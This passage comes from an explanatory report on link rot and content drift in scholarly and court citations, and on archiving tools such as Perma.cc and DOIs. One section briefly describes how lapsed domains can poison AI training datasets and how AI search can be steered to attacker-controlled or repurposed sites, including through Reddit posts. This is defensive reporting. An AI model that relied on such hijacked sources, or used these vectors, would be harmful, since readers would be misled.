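Spinellis's follow-up supports the last explanation. When he retested the same addresses in August 2002, about 60% of the four-year-old links still worked, rather than the 50% he had predicted. At the ages he could compare, three to five years, links from 1997 to 1999 had survived better than those from 1995 to 1997. Comparing links of the same age is a fair way to tell whether the web has become more or less stable.

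Part of the difference may also come from how the researchers collected the addresses. McCown and colleagues took theirs from working hyperlinks in web pages. For *Communications of the ACM*, Spinellis had to extract addresses from the text of PDF files, where a line break can cut an address in two. Only 63% of these addresses worked, compared with 77% for *IEEE Computer*, whose articles mostly had tagged links. Spinellis thinks the tagging probably explains the gap. An address damaged in extraction fails whatever its age, so such errors would look like a large loss in the first year and make the estimated half-life too short. Four years is therefore probably an underestimate even for links from the 1990s.

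### One article in five

Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues carried out the largest of these studies. They collected more than 3.5 million articles published between 1997 and 2012 from the publisher Elsevier, the preprint archive arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science) and PubMed Central, an open archive of mostly biomedical papers. After removing short items and articles outside science, technology and medicine, they had about 1.84 million.

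Klein and colleagues left out links to other journal articles, because publishers and libraries already had arrangements to keep those available. They tested only links to what they call the "web at large", which includes software, project sites, blogs and data. About 393,000 of the articles, or 21%, had at least one such link, and together these articles contained just over a million of them.

| Source | Articles | Share linking to the web at large | Links tested | Dead links in articles from 2012 |
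|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 707,667 | 20% | 346,177 | 13% |
| Elsevier | 655,040 | 14% | 232,712 | 22% |
| PubMed Central | 479,194 | 33% | 480,853 | 14% |

The last column comes from the team's summary for LSE (2015). These figures come from a program that requested every address, followed redirects and counted a link as working if the final response had a status code in the 200s. The program retried the failures two weeks later. The team did not look at the pages, so soft 404s and redirects to home pages counted as working, and the true losses are probably higher.

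To allow for content drift, the team also searched six web archives for the snapshot of each page closest to the article's publication date. For about 75% of the links, no archive had a snapshot from within two weeks of publication, according to an article quoted in infoDOCKET's *The trouble with reference rot* (2015).

The team then sorted the articles into three groups. An article is "immune" if it has no links to the web at large. It is "infected" if at least one of those links is dead or at least one linked page has no timely snapshot in an archive. The rest are "healthy". One in five recent articles was infected, as were seven in ten of those that linked to the web at large.

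These shares, including the seven in ten, are better understood as the proportion of articles with at least one source that a reader cannot fully verify than as the proportion with lost sources. Some of those sources are gone, some have changed, and others are intact but have no early copy to prove it. An article whose links all work and whose linked pages have never changed still counts as infected if no archive copied one of those pages in time. Of the arXiv articles from 2004 that linked to the web at large, 64% were infected, but only 29% had a dead link. For Elsevier the figures were 67% and 57%, and for PubMed Central 62% and 59%.

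The one-in-five figure is also an extrapolation. For each year, the team took the share of affected articles in the Elsevier collection and applied it to the estimated number of scientific articles worldwide. They chose Elsevier because its output had grown at about the same rate as the literature as a whole. But similar growth doesn't show that authors elsewhere link to the web equally often, and authors in PubMed Central linked to it more than twice as often. If other publishers' articles resemble those in PubMed Central more than Elsevier's, the true share is higher than one in five.

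The share of Elsevier articles with a dead link rose from 0.4% for 1997 to 8.9% for 2004 because far more authors were citing web pages. Among articles that linked to the web at large, 80% of the few from 1997 had a dead link, compared with 57% of those from 2004.

### Health journals

Health research has been part of this work from early on. *Going, Going, Still There*, a 2005 article about a service for archiving cited pages, lists what health researchers typically link to: organisations' descriptions of themselves, unpublished reports, online questionnaires and data files from national statistics offices. A publisher's journal archive would contain none of these.

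Liebler and Liebert summarise two measurements. In the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *Science*, 3.8% of web references were dead three months after publication, 10% after 15 months and 13% after 27 months. A separate study tested 10,208 addresses from records in MEDLINE, a database of medical articles, from 1994 to 2006. About 81% were generally available over a month of checks, and 78% still contained the information the article described. That gap is much smaller than the one Zittrain and colleagues found in the Harvard journals, where about a third of the pages that returned a 200 status code failed the hand check. The two teams may have judged pages by different standards, or medical authors may link to pages that change less.

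### Software and data

Later research has focused on material that authors deposit themselves. In *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined 2,196 papers published at four leading software engineering conferences from 2017 to 2022. Of these, 1,487 linked to an artifact, meaning code, data or other material that accompanies the paper. The researchers opened each link by hand and found that 29.8% of the links from 2017 were dead, as were 22.6% of those from 2018 and about 5% or less of those from each later year, including 4.8% from 2022.

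Gradual decay would not normally produce such a sharp drop between 2018 and 2019. Authors were also changing where they kept their artifacts. In 2017, 55.6% of artifacts were on personal or institutional websites or on file-sharing services such as Dropbox and Google Drive. By 2022 that share had fallen to 19.7%, as more authors used GitHub, a site for sharing code, or Zenodo, a research archive. Over all years, 32.6% of the artifacts on file-sharing services and 11.8% of those on personal homepages had become unavailable, compared with 6.4% on GitHub and 7.1% on Zenodo and similar platforms.

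The choice of host explains only part of the loss. Even if every 2017 artifact outside GitHub had been on a file-sharing service, these average rates would predict a loss of about 21%, well short of the 29.8% that Liu and colleagues found. Age must account for part of the rest. In 2019, Timperley and colleagues found that 5.4% of artifact links from 2018 were dead, and Liu and colleagues later found 22.6%. The two teams did not cover exactly the same publications, but the comparison suggests that more links from 2022 will also die.

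The figures for GitHub and Zenodo are also hard to compare. No artifacts from 2017 were on Zenodo, so its links were newer on average and should have failed less often for that reason alone. A working GitHub link leads to the newest version of the code, which may not be the version the paper describes, since more than half of the artifacts were updated after the conference.

### Repositories that closed

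University libraries set up repositories to keep papers and data available for the long term. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, by George Macgregor and Joy Davidson, tests whether the repositories themselves have lasted. They combined current directories of repositories with one from 2006 that survives in the Wayback Machine, and tested 3,751 European repositories in June 2025. They classed 824 of them, or 22%, as dead, including 751 whose domain names no longer existed. The share was 33% among repositories devoted to a single discipline and 20% among those run by institutions.

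They then searched CORE, a large collection of open-access research, for works that refer to addresses at the dead repositories. They found 12,040 works containing 19,248 such references. This probably undercounts the broken references, since CORE does not have the full text of every work. Some of the dead repositories are what Macgregor and Davidson call "zombies", which reopened at a new address without redirecting visitors from the old one, so a reader who knows a paper's title may still find it there.

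Many references were broken from the start. Macgregor and Davidson could compare the publication date with the date the repository disappeared for 10,375 works. In 2,801 of them (27%, though the paper reports almost 37%), the repository was already dead when the work came out, typically for about two years. They suspect that scholars save papers in reference-management software and later cite them from there without revisiting the address.

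The 27% may be too high. The paper estimates when a repository closed from the date of its last snapshot in the Wayback Machine. If the archive stopped visiting a site a year or two before it closed, some references would be counted as already dead at publication although they still worked. The paper also estimates that Europe will lose a further 442 repositories by 2034, but its stated rate of decline, 1.07% a year, gives about 300.

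### How the fields compare

Legal and scientific authors link to the web for different reasons. The Harvard journals cited cases and journal articles in their printed form, so most of their links led to material that isn't systematically published in print, such as news stories, government documents and company websites. Scientists link to software, data and project pages, often their own or a colleague's. In both fields, the studies mostly leave out the sources that libraries preserve best, so a dead-link rate of 50% does not mean readers have lost half of all references.

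Careful checking before publication does not prevent later losses. The editors of both magazines in Spinellis's study tested addresses before printing them, and law review editors compare footnotes with their sources, yet more than half of the Harvard links were lost. Such checks can catch a mistyped address or a page that does not support the claim, but they do not affect what the website's owner does later. They are most useful against links that die while an article is awaiting publication. Rumsey's results suggest this was common in law reviews, because more than a third of the links in articles from 2001 were dead by June of that year.

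A domain name's ending is a poor guide to how long a page will last. Spinellis found that .com and .edu addresses failed equally often and .org addresses slightly less often. McCown and colleagues also found that .org addresses failed less often than .edu addresses, 30% of which were dead. Liebler and Liebert found no difference between government and other sites, while the Chesapeake group found that half of its .gov addresses were dead after about six years. Government addresses can disappear for political reasons as well as technical ones. A new administration replaces the entire White House website on inauguration day, which breaks links to its predecessor's pages.

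Who maintains the page seems to matter more. In *D-Lib*, 52% of links to personal homepages were dead, compared with 30% of all links, and the software engineers' artifacts disappeared from homepages almost twice as often as from GitHub. When students and researchers change universities, their pages often disappear. Spinellis did not see this effect. In his study, 24% of links to personal directories failed, compared with 28% of other links. But his links were at most about five years old, so many of the pages' owners may not yet have moved on.

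## Pages that still load but no longer say the same thing

Most of the counts above come from programs that request an address and record the status code. They cannot detect a change in a page's text, because the server returns a 200 whether or not the text has changed. Some servers also send a version label or the date of the last change, but a checker can use these only if it kept the earlier values. Readers get no warning either, because the page opens normally.

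### How content changes behind a working address

In the simplest case, the owner edits the page in place. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona Free Enterprise Club's Freedom Club PAC v. Bennett* (2011) concerned public funding for election campaigns. Before oral argument, the responsible state commission's website said that voters had passed the law "to level the playing field when it comes to running for office". In a footnote that Election Law Blog reproduces, Chief Justice John Roberts observed that the site now gave a different purpose, "to restore citizen participation and confidence in our political system". The change mattered because the Court does not accept levelling the playing field as a reason to burden political speech. The old wording survived in a brief that had quoted it.

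A silent correction is an edit that fixes a mistake without a note. The page becomes more accurate, but a document that quoted the old figure now seems to misquote its source. If an AI agent wrote the document, a reader may conclude that the agent invented the figure. The ABA Journal's *Link rot in SCOTUS decisions documented; half don't go to original material* mentions that some pages linked in Supreme Court decisions had changed without any notice of the update.

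Sometimes the old page is gone and the link loads something else, such as a soft 404 or, after a redirect, the site's home page. Among the Supreme Court links that Zittrain and colleagues checked, these cases far outnumbered updated pages.

A domain can also lapse and pass to a new owner, who puts up a different site. Every citation to the old site then fails at once, even those to pages the original owner never edited.

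### Comparing snapshots with the live page

Jones and colleagues measured how often such changes affect scientific articles. They started from the million or so links to the web at large that Klein and colleagues had collected from articles published between 1997 and 2012. To find out what each page had contained when the author cited it, they searched 19 web archives for the last snapshot before the article's publication and the first one after it. If the two had the same text, the page had probably not changed in between, so the team treated the snapshot closer to publication as a copy of what the author had seen. In August 2015 they compared that copy with the live page.

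They found a usable pair of snapshots for 648,253 links, and the two texts matched for 313,591 of these. By 2015, 67,071 of the matched links no longer returned a page. The team dropped another 5,429, mostly because the address now returned a different type of file. Of the remaining 241,091 links, the live text was the same as the snapshot for 57,026 (24%) and different for 184,065 (76%). Because the program followed redirects and compared whatever text it received, home pages and soft 404s would have counted as changed content.

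The comparison used four measures, each scaled from 0 to 100. Jones and colleagues illustrate them with short sentences. The table compares "birds eat cats" with two alternatives.

| Measure | What it compares | "cats eat birds" | "birds eat cake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simhash | 64-bit fingerprints computed from short runs of text | 67.2 | 73.4 |
| Jaccard | Shared characters as a fraction of all distinct characters | 100 | 90.9 |
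| Sørensen–Dice | Twice the shared characters, divided by the sum of the two counts | 100 | 95.2 |
| Cosine | Words, weighted by how distinctive they are | 100 | 50.3 |
| Average | | 91.8 | 77.5 |

The team counted two texts as the same only if they scored 100 on all four measures. They tested this rule on 120,734 pairs of snapshots for which the server had sent the same version label or modification date both times. Of these pairs, 98.9% scored 100 on every measure, so the rule rarely misclassifies identical text as changed.

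### How much of the change matters

The 76% is the share of pages whose text changed at all. That is broader than Jones and colleagues' definition of content drift, since under their scoring rule a new copyright year in the footer could count as a change. In *Content referenced in scholarly articles is drifting*, Klein and Van de Sompel describe the result more cautiously, saying that as much as 75% of the content had changed "to some degree" in three years.

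Boilerplate, meaning the menus, footers and notices that repeat across a site, probably accounts for part of the 76%. The paper describes how the team removed markup and the banners that archives add to snapshots, but doesn't mention removing a site's own boilerplate. The matching rule filtered out some boilerplate changes, because a page with a daily news list would rarely have two identical snapshots and so would seldom have entered the comparison. But a redesign or a new copyright year would still have counted as a change, and at least two and a half years passed between an article's publication and the comparison.

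The same filter could also make the 76% too low. For 334,662 links, or 52% of those with usable pairs, the text had already changed between the two snapshots, so the team could not include them. David Rosenthal concludes in his blog post *Reference rot is worse than you think* (2016) that these pages were probably unstable when authors cited them. He goes too far in calling the changes significant, because any score below 100 put a pair in this group, and the two snapshots could be far apart in time. Still, pages that had changed once had probably changed again by 2015. Jones and colleagues assumed that the 76% applied to these links as well and estimated that 83% of all the links they could process were dead or had changed. They acknowledge that nobody can verify this assumption.

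They also report a more lenient count, which treats any page with an average score above 80 as similar enough. About 60% of the links in 2012 articles from Elsevier and PubMed Central passed, as did about 70% of those from arXiv. Only about 25% were completely unchanged. For 2009 articles, about 40% of the links from Elsevier and PubMed Central passed, and about 60% of those from arXiv. The links that didn't pass were dead or led to pages that had changed more.

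Pages with a score of 80 are less similar than one might expect, because two of the measures, Jaccard and Sørensen–Dice, compare only which characters each page contains. The phrase "birds eat cats" has ten distinct characters, including the space, and "birds eat cake" has the same ten plus a "k", so their Jaccard score is 10/11, or 90.9. Almost any two English pages of ordinary length contain nearly the same characters, so unrelated pages would score close to 100 on both measures. Unrelated Simhash fingerprints agree on about half of their bits by chance, for a score of around 50. Even with a cosine score of zero, two unrelated pages would therefore average about 60. A score of 80 is roughly halfway between unrelated and identical, so some pages that passed the lenient test may have changed a great deal.

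When people opened the pages and looked for the cited material, they found much smaller losses, rejecting 13% of the working links in the New York Times study and 22% (76 of 353) in the Supreme Court study. Jones and colleagues compare their 76% with about 50% from the Supreme Court study, but the 50% includes links that had failed outright, so 22% is the better comparison. The studies also differ in their documents and the ages of their links, so the method does not explain the whole gap. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* reports that Massicotte and Botter (2017) found content drift of about 50% in a study of doctoral theses.

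Andrew Jackson made an earlier estimate by sampling a thousand addresses a year from the UK Web Archive's holdings for 2004 to 2013. Jones and colleagues report that after two years, about 40% were gone and 40% were "unrecognizably different". They put the combined loss at 60%, so the second 40% is presumably a share of the pages that still loaded. Jackson used the Spamsum measure, which Jones and colleagues tried and abandoned because it needs more than four kilobytes of text. About 70% of their comparisons fell short of that, so Jackson's figure may be unreliable for short pages.

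Whether a change matters also depends on why the author cited the page. The most cited address in the collection, with 6,697 links, was the home page of R, a programming language for statistics. Authors who cite it usually mean the software, so a new front page does no harm. About a third of the links led to a site's front page. Jones and colleagues accept that drift may matter less for such links, but point out that proving this would require asking authors what they meant.

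Even a high similarity score does not show that a page still supports a specific claim. Three of the four measures give a perfect score when comparing "cats eat birds" with "birds eat cats", although the meaning is reversed. On the Arizona commission's page, a few changed words in one sentence altered the site's description of a law's purpose. The 76% figure shows that most cited pages change, but not that three quarters of citations have lost their support.

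### When someone else takes over the address

Justice Alito's footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court video game case cites two web sources about *School Shooter*, a Time magazine article for the game itself and ssnat.com for its withdrawal and possible return. When the ssnat.com page changed, only the second point lost its source.

The message that replaced the site gave the volume, page and footnote number of Alito's citation and mentioned that "someone else might have come along and purchased the domain". Somebody had written it for people who came from the opinion, although the blog post *Snarky error message comments on the transience of linked information* (2013) links to it under the title "404 Error – File Not Found" and the ABA Journal called it an error message.

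This owner chose to reveal what had happened. An owner with other aims could have posted a different account of the game under the old headline, and readers who followed the link in Alito's opinion would have had little reason to doubt it.

*Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) describes what usually happens when the owner of a .com or similar domain misses the renewal date. The owner often has 30 to 45 days to renew as normal and another 30 days to recover the name. Five days after that, anyone can register it. There is no standard way to alert users when a domain changes owner.

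Muzammil and colleagues, some of whom work at the internet security company Infoblox, detected 1.5 million such re-registrations in 32 days in July and August 2025. Infoblox handles domain lookups for large organisations, and its customers' networks looked up about 66,000 of these names after re-registration. Of those, 13.9% were malicious, according to the company's existing records and the team's own classifier. Most of the newly identified malicious sites promoted gambling. One had replaced a site that the organisers of an academic conference, IEEE ICDL, created in 2023. A site about books on clothing, online since 1998, had also become a gambling portal.

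The 13.9% understates the problem for citations. The team classed the other 86.1% as benign, but that category covers blank pages, error screens and advertisements for the domain itself, none of which would help someone looking for a cited source. However, some lookups came from websites that automatically load files from the old address, not from people following links. The records usually hide owners' names, so the team assumed each re-registration involved a new owner.

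AI training data can have the same weakness. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten image collections that consist of lists of web addresses. Users must download the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the list came out. In every collection, some images were on lapsed domains that anyone could register, so a new owner could have replaced them. At the time, the team knew of no real attack of this kind. They proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and the maintainers of six collections adopted the idea. However, an image also fails this check if it has changed harmlessly, such as by being resized.

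Research agents can reach such a site without an old list, because they read live pages while they work. In 2025 James Brockbank of the marketing agency Digitaloft asked ChatGPT to recommend online casinos and bookmakers, then checked the sources it cited. One was at the former address of NVA, an arts charity that closed in 2018. The BBC, CNN and Bloomberg had linked to that domain, which now promoted casinos. Others were at the former addresses of a drug and alcohol charity and a bag retailer. Brockbank believes ChatGPT picked these pages because of the domains' old reputations. That is plausible, but he did not test it.

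His examples show that ChatGPT sometimes cited repurposed domains, but not how often. Search Engine Journal notes that they come from personal testing, not a comprehensive study. Gambling also attracts an unusual amount of spam, so the rate for other subjects is probably lower.

Agents can come across many such sites. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes a network that the advertising security company DoubleVerify uncovered. Its operators used a language model to fill more than 200 sites with articles to earn money from advertising. Many of the domains had carried legitimate content until their owners let them lapse, and one was connected to a financial blogger who had died. The articles often made little sense, so a capable agent might reject them, but articles that stayed close to a site's old subject would be harder to spot.

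Other evidence concerns hostile pages more generally. For *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026), Netcraft, which sells protection against online fraud, asked four AI answer engines for brands' web pages in nearly 3,000 queries. Some of the links it received led to live sites that attackers controlled, whereas the wrong links in its 2025 tests had mostly led to unclaimed or parked domains. Outsiders can also mislead research agents without owning the domain, by posting on sites such as Reddit, Cornell University researchers found, according to 404 Media's *It is trivially easy to use Reddit to manipulate AI search*.

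### What it takes to detect a change

A checker first needs an earlier copy of the page. The U.S. Supreme Court now tries to save a PDF of the web material its opinions cite, according to *Online Sources Cited in Opinions*. Jones and colleagues could confirm a faithful snapshot for only about 30% of the links in the scientific articles. If there is no full copy, a quotation may be enough, as in the Arizona case.

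Without either, the domain's registration date can still be a warning sign. If the current registration began after the citation, the name must have lapsed in between. Muzammil and colleagues detect re-registrations similarly, by comparing the creation dates in old and new records. But the date doesn't show whether the new owner kept the old content. It also doesn't reveal domains that changed hands without lapsing, or sites whose owners have lost control of some pages. For example, Brockbank found casino pages on a practising California lawyer's site and believes that someone had hacked it.

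A checker with an earlier copy also needs a rule for how much difference counts. Requiring an exact match is too strict for most web pages, because many change slightly between visits. Artificial Wasteland, a small project that monitors the 2,870 sources it cites, describes its rule in *Whether the Source Still Says It*. The project first loaded each page in a sample twice on the same day. It now counts a page as changed only if the difference exceeds 95% of those same-day differences. This avoids many false alarms but misses small edits. The largest same-day difference came from an address that returned a whole document on one visit and eleven words on the other, both with a 200 (success) status code.

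The project splits both versions of a page into overlapping runs of eight words and calculates the share of all distinct runs that appear in both. A page of 100 words has 93 such runs. Changing one word in the middle replaces eight of them, so the two versions share 85 of 101 distinct runs, a similarity of 84%. On a page of 3,000 words, the similarity after the same edit is 99.5%. Adding a 20-word cookie notice to the short page lowers its similarity to 82%. A new notice on a short page therefore reduces similarity much more than a one-word edit that reverses a finding in a long report.

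A page can still load after its text has changed, so a checker also has to look for the passage that supports the claim. This is easy to automate if the author recorded a phrase from the source, but Artificial Wasteland found that many of its own citations only described the source in words that never appeared on the page. It also found that 260 of its sources ask AI crawlers to stay away, so a program that respects those requests cannot repeat the check on them.

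A page that still contains the exact phrase may no longer support the same claim, since the publisher could have added a retraction above the phrase or moved it into a list of claims that turned out to be false. If the phrase is missing, the page may still make the same point in other words. A person or a capable model has to read the old and new passages in context to settle such cases.

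## Permanent archiving and persistent identifiers

A reader needs a copy from around the time of the citation to compare a cited page with its earlier text. Lawyers and courts increasingly make that copy themselves when they cite the page. Scholarly publishers rely more on persistent identifiers, which they can redirect when an article moves. Wikipedia's editors rely heavily on a program that looks for an old snapshot after a link dies.

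### One Perma.cc record

A footnote in the *Harvard Law Review* cites Charles Pierce's November 2011 Esquire article about the Occupy protests. The footnote gives the article's own address, then a Perma.cc address ending in the code 48VC-ZS62. *Getting Started*, part of Perma.cc's user guide, presents this as a common way to cite a saved page.

Anyone can open a Perma.cc account and save ten pages as a trial. Academic libraries and courts can become "registrars" for free, and people affiliated with them can then save unlimited pages. Others pay, and Perma.cc's *FAQ* uses $10 a month for ten links in its billing examples.

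When a user enters a page's address, Perma.cc's software visits the page and saves what it finds in two formats, according to Perma.cc's *Perma Records & Links*. One is a WARC file, the standard format for web archives, which keeps the page's text, images and code so that a browser can display them again. The other is a screenshot. The software doesn't save the pages that the page links to. The user should check that the copy looks right and can delete it within 24 hours, after which it joins the permanent collection.

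If the capture fails, the user can upload an image or a PDF instead. Lewis & Clark Law Library suggests this to law review students when a site blocks Perma.cc's tools. An uploaded file is weaker evidence than an automatic capture because readers have to trust that the uploader did not alter it.

Even an automatic capture shows the page only as it was on the day of the capture. Pierce's article is older than Perma.cc, so the record cannot show the page as it first appeared. If a journal's editors save all of an author's sources shortly before publication, the copies may differ from what the author read months earlier.

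The person who makes a record is responsible for checking it. That person usually has the support of a registrar library, which trains users, sets up accounts for journals and can monitor how they use the service. But neither the library nor the software checks that the saved page is the right source. Georgetown Law Writing Center's *Bluebook Rule 18* (2026), a guide to citing online sources, includes a sample citation for a New York Times article about ChatGPT users who lost touch with reality. The web address in the citation, judging by its wording, belongs to an article about e-bike accidents in California. The citation also includes a Perma Link, which can only preserve the page someone submitted, whether or not it is the right one.

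A file can also change after capture, for example if someone tampers with it while moving it to a new host. Perma.cc's *Perma Tools* includes software for signing archive files. A digital signature lets anyone check whether a file has changed since it was signed, but not whether the capture was accurate.

A Perma Link opens the archived page first, and the reader can switch to the screenshot or the live page. Printing the original address beside the link lets readers see where the source came from without clicking, and gives them another way to reach it. Perma.cc credits this point to Herbert Van de Sompel, whose team also measured content drift. The Perma Link can also help when the original address contains a mistake. One page of the user guide misspells "street" as "steret" in Pierce's address, so that address may not work, but the Perma Link beside it is correct.

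Some Perma.cc records are private. If a site has specifically excluded Perma.cc, the service saves the page but shows it only to the user, organisation and library responsible for the record. The same happens after a valid copyright takedown notice. According to Gettysburg College's *Perma.cc*, copies of paywalled news articles are also private. Users can make a public record private later. A private copy still exists, but a reader who follows the footnote finds only a notice and has to ask someone with access.

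### If Perma.cc closes

Perma.cc cannot guarantee that its records will last forever. Under its *Contingency Plan*, if the service had to shut down, it would stop accepting new pages but keep existing links working for at least two years. In that time it would look for a new host such as the Internet Archive, help users export their records, and publish a file matching each Perma Link to its original address and any other copies.

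Under Perma.cc's plan, if nobody took over the whole collection, a simple server would redirect each link to the best available alternative for at least another ten years. The last alternative would be the original web page, so the link would fail if that page had died and no other copy was online. A copy of the database would stay at the Harvard Law Library. The plan describes Perma.cc's present intentions, which it may change at any time, and gives users no legal rights.

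Most published figures on adoption are old. Brett (2018), in *Perma.cc at CALICon2018!*, reported about 750,000 records, 22,000 user accounts and 225 institutions. Perma.cc's home page gives a lower figure of over 150 journals, courts and universities, which is probably out of date or counts something narrower. Institutions are still joining, and Ohio University (2026), for example, now offers unlimited links to its staff and students. These totals don't measure the proportion of web citations that have a saved copy, which would be more useful to know.

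### Courts that keep their own copies

Courts can use Perma.cc, but some also run their own archives. The U.S. Supreme Court originally kept its copies on paper. The Library of Congress (2014) reported that the Court would put printouts of cited websites in its case files, where people could see them only in Washington.

In October 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court announced that it was posting the web material cited in its opinions on its website, starting with the 2005 term. Free Government Information quotes the announcement, which said the Clerk's Office would continue to keep paper copies. The Court first cited web pages in 1996, so the online collection omits about nine years of citations. Even for later opinions, the Court says only that "an attempt is made" to save the cited material as a PDF.

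Price (2017) reported in *New Service Works to Improve Link Rot Problem* that the law library at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with a developer on a service that takes a snapshot of every web source the Court cites, immediately after the Court issues an opinion. This provides a copy from outside the Court, but if a page changed while the justices were still writing, the snapshot would show the changed version.

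Librarians at the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, began saving cited web pages as PDFs in 2008. By the end of 2015 they had found 643 opinions that cited online sources, about 80 a year, some with as many as 30 links.

The PDFs were on the court's website, but legal researchers could easily miss them. The Ninth Circuit's *Court of Appeals Moves to Preserve Citations to Online Resources* (2015) announced that from January 4, 2016, new PDFs would go straight into each case's official docket, where anyone who looks up the case in PACER, the federal courts' public records system, can find them. Two other federal appeals courts, the Eleventh and District of Columbia Circuits, were already doing this. The older PDFs remain in a separate collection, which the Ninth Circuit's *Guides and Resources* still listed in November 2026.

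The index to that collection also records what the Ninth Circuit librarians could not save. *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp.* was about a home video that YouTube had taken down after a copyright complaint. The opinion links to the video, and the librarians wrote "can't capture video" beside the link. They also marked links to the Oxford English Dictionary, which requires a subscription, as unavailable to the public.

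Other notes concern shortened links, which depend on both the shortening service and the page itself. For one 2015 opinion, the librarians wrote out the full addresses behind seven short links. For another opinion from that year, the index gives only the short links, so if the shortening service failed, only the court's PDFs would show where the links had led.

According to the Ninth Circuit, the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, has advised all of them to preserve the online sources they cite. But a memorandum that Eltis reprints in *Appendix* shows that the Conference's 2009 policy asked courts only to consider preserving all such material, and left the decision on each source to the judge.

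Court librarians saved cited pages in a six-month pilot, which became the basis for a set of suggested practices. As quoted in beSpacific's *US Courts*, these practices call for a judge's staff to download a copy of the cited page and file it with the opinion, where the public can retrieve it for free. Judges decide what to save, so practice can vary even within one court.

### What the citation manuals require

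American legal scholars mostly follow *The Bluebook*, a citation manual produced by the editors of four law reviews. The 21st edition encouraged authors to archive internet sources only if a reliable tool was available. The 22nd edition, published in May 2025, requires them to capture all the online content they cite and store it permanently. Goodson Law Library's *Bluebook 22d Edition Now Available* (2025) quotes both versions of the rule. Perma.cc's FAQ still has the older wording.

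Authors can comply by adding a link from an archive such as Perma.cc, in brackets after the original address, or by saving the page in a fixed form, such as a PDF, and depositing it with an organisation that readers can contact. A citation to a deposited copy ends with a note such as "on file with the Columbia Law Review". The deposited copy protects the source as well as an archive link does if the journal keeps its files in order, but readers have to write to the journal to see it.

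The rule has exceptions. According to Lewis & Clark Law Library, exact copies of print sources, including most journal articles, usually do not need an archive link. The rule also applies mainly to scholarly writing, and the Georgetown guide refers practising lawyers to a separate part of the manual.

The Bluebook's *Twenty-Second Edition Information* also announced new rules for AI-generated content. An author who cites a chatbot's answer must keep a screenshot of it on file as a PDF and state where it is. The citation also includes the model's name, the name of the person who wrote the prompt, the exact prompt and its date. Search engine results need a similar record. Chatbot answers and search results are hard to recover without a saved copy, because entering the same words again may produce something different.

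*The Chicago Manual of Style*, which many publishers in other fields use, gives advice rather than a strict requirement. Its *Citation, Documentation of Sources* answers an early 2025 question from an editor who found that US government health agencies had removed some of the pages cited in a client's white paper, which was already in layout.

The manual's editors recommend citing an archived version if one exists, after checking that it still supports the text. Their example is a Wayback Machine snapshot of a page that had disappeared from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention website. If nobody can find a copy, the author can revise the passage or, as a last resort, add "page no longer available". To avoid the problem, the editors advise authors to save every web page they consult and, where possible, create an archived version themselves. This would capture the page closer to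 the time the author read it than an editor's check before publication would.

### How a DOI leads to an article

A persistent identifier gives a work a name that stays the same when its web address changes. The most common type in scholarship is the digital object identifier, or DOI. Dulin and Ziegler's *Scaling Up Perma.cc* (2017), for example, has the DOI 10.1045/may2017-dulin. The part before the slash identifies the organisation that registered the DOI, and the part after the slash distinguishes this article from the organisation's others.

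When a reader clicks a DOI, the browser contacts a central service called a resolver. The resolver looks up the article's current address in a registry and redirects the browser there. The browser then requests the article from the publisher's server, as it would any other web page.

If the publisher moves the article, it updates the address in the registry, and every existing citation with that DOI leads to the new location. Publishers usually pay fees to register DOIs through an agency, such as Crossref for journal articles, and the agency relies on them to report changes. If a publisher moves an article without updating the registry or redirecting the old address, the DOI breaks like an ordinary link.

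The "zombie" repositories that Macgregor and Davidson found in Europe had reopened at new addresses without redirects. Citations to their contents would still work if they had used DOIs and the operators had kept those DOIs up to date. A DOI cannot help if a repository closes and nobody takes over its contents, because there is no new address to register.

*Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* also found that more than 40% of the machine interfaces that programs use to collect the repositories' records were dead, about twice the share of dead repositories. A program can therefore lose access to a collection that people can still browse.

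Something similar happens with DOIs. In *On the Persistence of Persistent Identifiers of the Scholarly Web* (2020), Martin Klein and Lyudmila Balakireva requested each of 10,000 randomly sampled DOIs in four ways: a simple request for only the headers that come before a page's content, an ordinary request from a program, a request with added details that a browser would normally send, and a request from a real Chrome browser controlled by a program. They also compared requests from different networks.

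The same DOI often gave different results depending on the request method and the network, and repeating the same request sometimes changed the response. The resolver only redirects the client, so these differences arose mainly on the publishers' servers. A publisher may, for instance, refuse a request that appears to come from a program, or recognise that a university network has a subscription. A failed automated check is therefore weak evidence that a DOI is broken, and a working DOI does not guarantee that a research agent can read the article.

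The registry stores an article's address and a description of it, but not the article itself. For *Digital Scholarly Journals Are Poorly Preserved* (2024), Martin Paul Eve checked about 7.4 million DOIs registered with Crossref against the holdings of major digital preservation archives. About 58% of the works were in at least one archive, and about 28%, or just over two million, appeared to be in none. He excluded the remaining 14%, for example because they were too recent or were not journal articles. Of the works he included, he found no archived copy for about 32%.

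The share of all scholarly articles without a preserved copy is probably lower than in Eve's sample. He took up to 1,000 works from each Crossref member, so a publisher with 1,000 articles counted as much as one with millions, and small publishers are less likely to pay for preservation. Some articles may also have had copies in places he didn't check, such as university repositories. Most of the unpreserved articles were presumably still on their publishers' websites, but if one of those publishers closed, its DOIs might no longer lead to the articles. If a preservation archive has copies, it can make them public and the DOIs can point there.

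Eve's findings show a gap in some libraries' advice. Gettysburg College tells users not to create a Perma Link for anything that already has a DOI, and most law reviews don't need one for a journal article. This advice makes sense for large publishers whose journals are in several archives. But if a small publisher's online journal isn't archived, the DOI may be the only protection, and it depends entirely on the publisher staying in business.

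Most web pages have no DOI. According to Ohio University, DOIs are consistently available only for government reports and scholarly sources such as journal articles and book chapters. A blogger or local newspaper has little reason to pay for identifiers and keep them up to date, so anyone who cites such pages has to save a copy or hope that an archive has one.

### Repairing links after they break

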